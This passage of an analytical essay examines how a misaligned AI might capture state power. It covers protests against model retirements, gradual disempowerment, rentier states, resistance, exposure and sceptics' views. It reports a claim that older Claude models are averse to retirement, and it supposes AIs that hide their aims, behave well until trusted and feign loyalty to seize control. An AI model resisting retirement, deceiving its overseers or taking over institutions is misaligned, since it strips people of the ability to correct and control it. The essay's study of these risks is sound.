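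Later protests have mostly relied on consumer pressure. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a user on OpenAI's forum described plans for a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 11 March 2026, the day the company was due to retire GPT-5.1. In November some users threatened to cancel over the planned end of GPT-5.6, and one compared it to losing a friend, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*. The GPT-4o campaign also continued. In October a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could run it, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports. If OpenAI agreed, it could no longer switch the model off.

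A Chinese case came closer to politics because the government was involved. New national rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, required companies not to encourage emotional dependence. At least two large platforms removed the AI companions that users had created. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) reports that users filed complaints and sued, but that the platforms had not responded publicly a month later. The users directed their anger at the companies rather than the rules, which may reflect the risks of protesting against the Chinese state more than the strength of their feelings.

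The closest thing to real partisans is a small group that objects to model retirements on the models' behalf. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) writes that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that retiring them is disrespectful. People who believe this could keep defending an AI after learning that it had its own goals, and some might defend it for that reason.

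### States that no longer need their citizens

An AI would need human supporters less if governments no longer depended on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because voters can punish them and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

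If AI systems did most of this work, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody would have to plan this. Each government would adopt AI because it saves money or helps it keep up with rivals, and because machines do not take bribes or build power bases of their own. Elections might continue while machines increasingly replaced the officials who carried out policy and the advisers who shaped it.

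They cite as evidence rentier states, which are funded by oil income or similar rents instead of taxes on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, accepts the comparison and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It exaggerates when it says that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia.

Venezuela supports the claim only in part. With oil revenue, Chávez could govern without relying on taxpayers, but he still needed voters. Maduro needed captured institutions to stay in power without their support.

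Many governments would not receive an oil-like income from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes countries that own the leading AI companies, such as the United States, from countries that pay to use foreign AI, such as the United Kingdom. It notes that about a third of the cost of employing someone in a rich country goes in tax. Suppose a worker costs £60,000 a year, of which £20,000 is tax, and a firm replaces the worker with a foreign AI service for £30,000. If the state taxes the firm's extra £30,000 of profit at 25 percent, it collects £7,500, which is £12,500 less than before.

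Such a government could not live on AI income the way a rentier state lives on oil. Workers still would not regain their influence, because they would no longer pay much tax or have any labour to withhold. The government might come to depend on the foreign company instead.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. In their account, each change makes the next one easier, and hardly anyone fights back effectively. Jedlička expects people who lose jobs or freedom to organise against AI, much as English textile workers organised to break machines in 1811 and 1812. Countries would also diverge because their laws and welfare systems differ. The prediction that people will lose power could even lead them to prevent it.

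Resistance is likely, but Jedlička's examples do not show that it would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance and policing could suppress a revolt. The outcome may depend on whether citizens resist while the state still needs them as soldiers and taxpayers, since refusing to serve or pay taxes may put little pressure on it later.

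Voters might also see no reason to resist. Rose Hadshar, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, described one possible future to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. Hardly anyone has a job, and parties compete by offering larger state payments. Big technology companies' AI systems help choose the candidates, and a few people who control the companies settle foreign policy and investment. Elections continue, and most voters are content because they are getting richer.

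Hadshar mainly described rule by a human elite. A misaligned AI could inherit the same arrangement, but its position would still depend on nobody being able to turn it off.

### If people found out

Discovering that an AI was capturing institutions might unite its opponents more than exposing a party leader would. Few people have a long-standing loyalty to rule by AI, and supporters of the politician it advises could demand that he replace it while still backing him and his policies. Graham and Svolik's respondents, by contrast, often had to choose the other party to punish an undemocratic candidate. In the coordination model, each opponent of the AI could therefore be more confident that others would join.

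To make the discovery convincing, a leader's opponents would have to show that the AI had hidden aims and that he was following them. Proof that he took an AI's advice would surprise few people, since politicians and judges already use AI openly and Albania's prime minister advertised his "AI minister". Peruvians could see Alberto Kouri take the money, but an AI's hidden aim might appear only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, and experts might disagree about whether the pattern was there.

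Partisans might also defend an AI that served them. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of people whose jobs and profits depend on the technology, opposed by a movement of those it has harmed. He adds a psychological division between people who grow attached to AI systems and people who react against them as a threat to their freedom. If the two camps came to match the existing parties, people would split along party lines over proof of the AI's role. A voter whose benefits had risen under the AI might know exactly what it was and still prefer it to the opposition.

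The AI's loyalists would need it to keep benefiting them, but once it controlled the army and the economy, it might have no reason to. Fidesz voters did not have this weakness, and Montesinos's associates could at least see that he needed them.

### The sceptics

Some sceptics doubt that institutions would ever give an AI that much control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world, and think people can keep control of that power. In their view, an organisation would want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so people would have many chances to notice that an AI was misaligned.

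Albania's slow progress with procurement fits this view, but Australia went ahead with Robodebt despite its own lawyers' warnings. Governments sometimes adopt software to save money or suit a minister, without waiting for proof that it works. An AI that behaved well until it had real power would also pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the usual pace of adoption, but one careless ministry might be enough for an AI to gain a foothold.

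Other sceptics accept that AI could help to capture a state but think the real danger is the person using it. Davidson focuses on this threat, though he does not dismiss misaligned AI. He points out that leaders who dismantle democracy today have to offer justifications that their human helpers can accept. A leader with obedient machines could drop the justifications. Davidson thinks such a leader could succeed with a tenth of the country's military AI if the rest did nothing during a crisis.

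The premises about coalitions and office support these sceptics. An ambitious president already has a party, and he can stand for election, sign decrees and credibly promise lasting jobs. A misaligned AI would have to rely on other people for all of this. As long as people staff the courts, ministries and armies, a president who uses a capable AI is therefore a more likely threat than an AI that controls a president.

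That would change if the president replaced his officials and soldiers with AI that had only pretended to be loyal to him.
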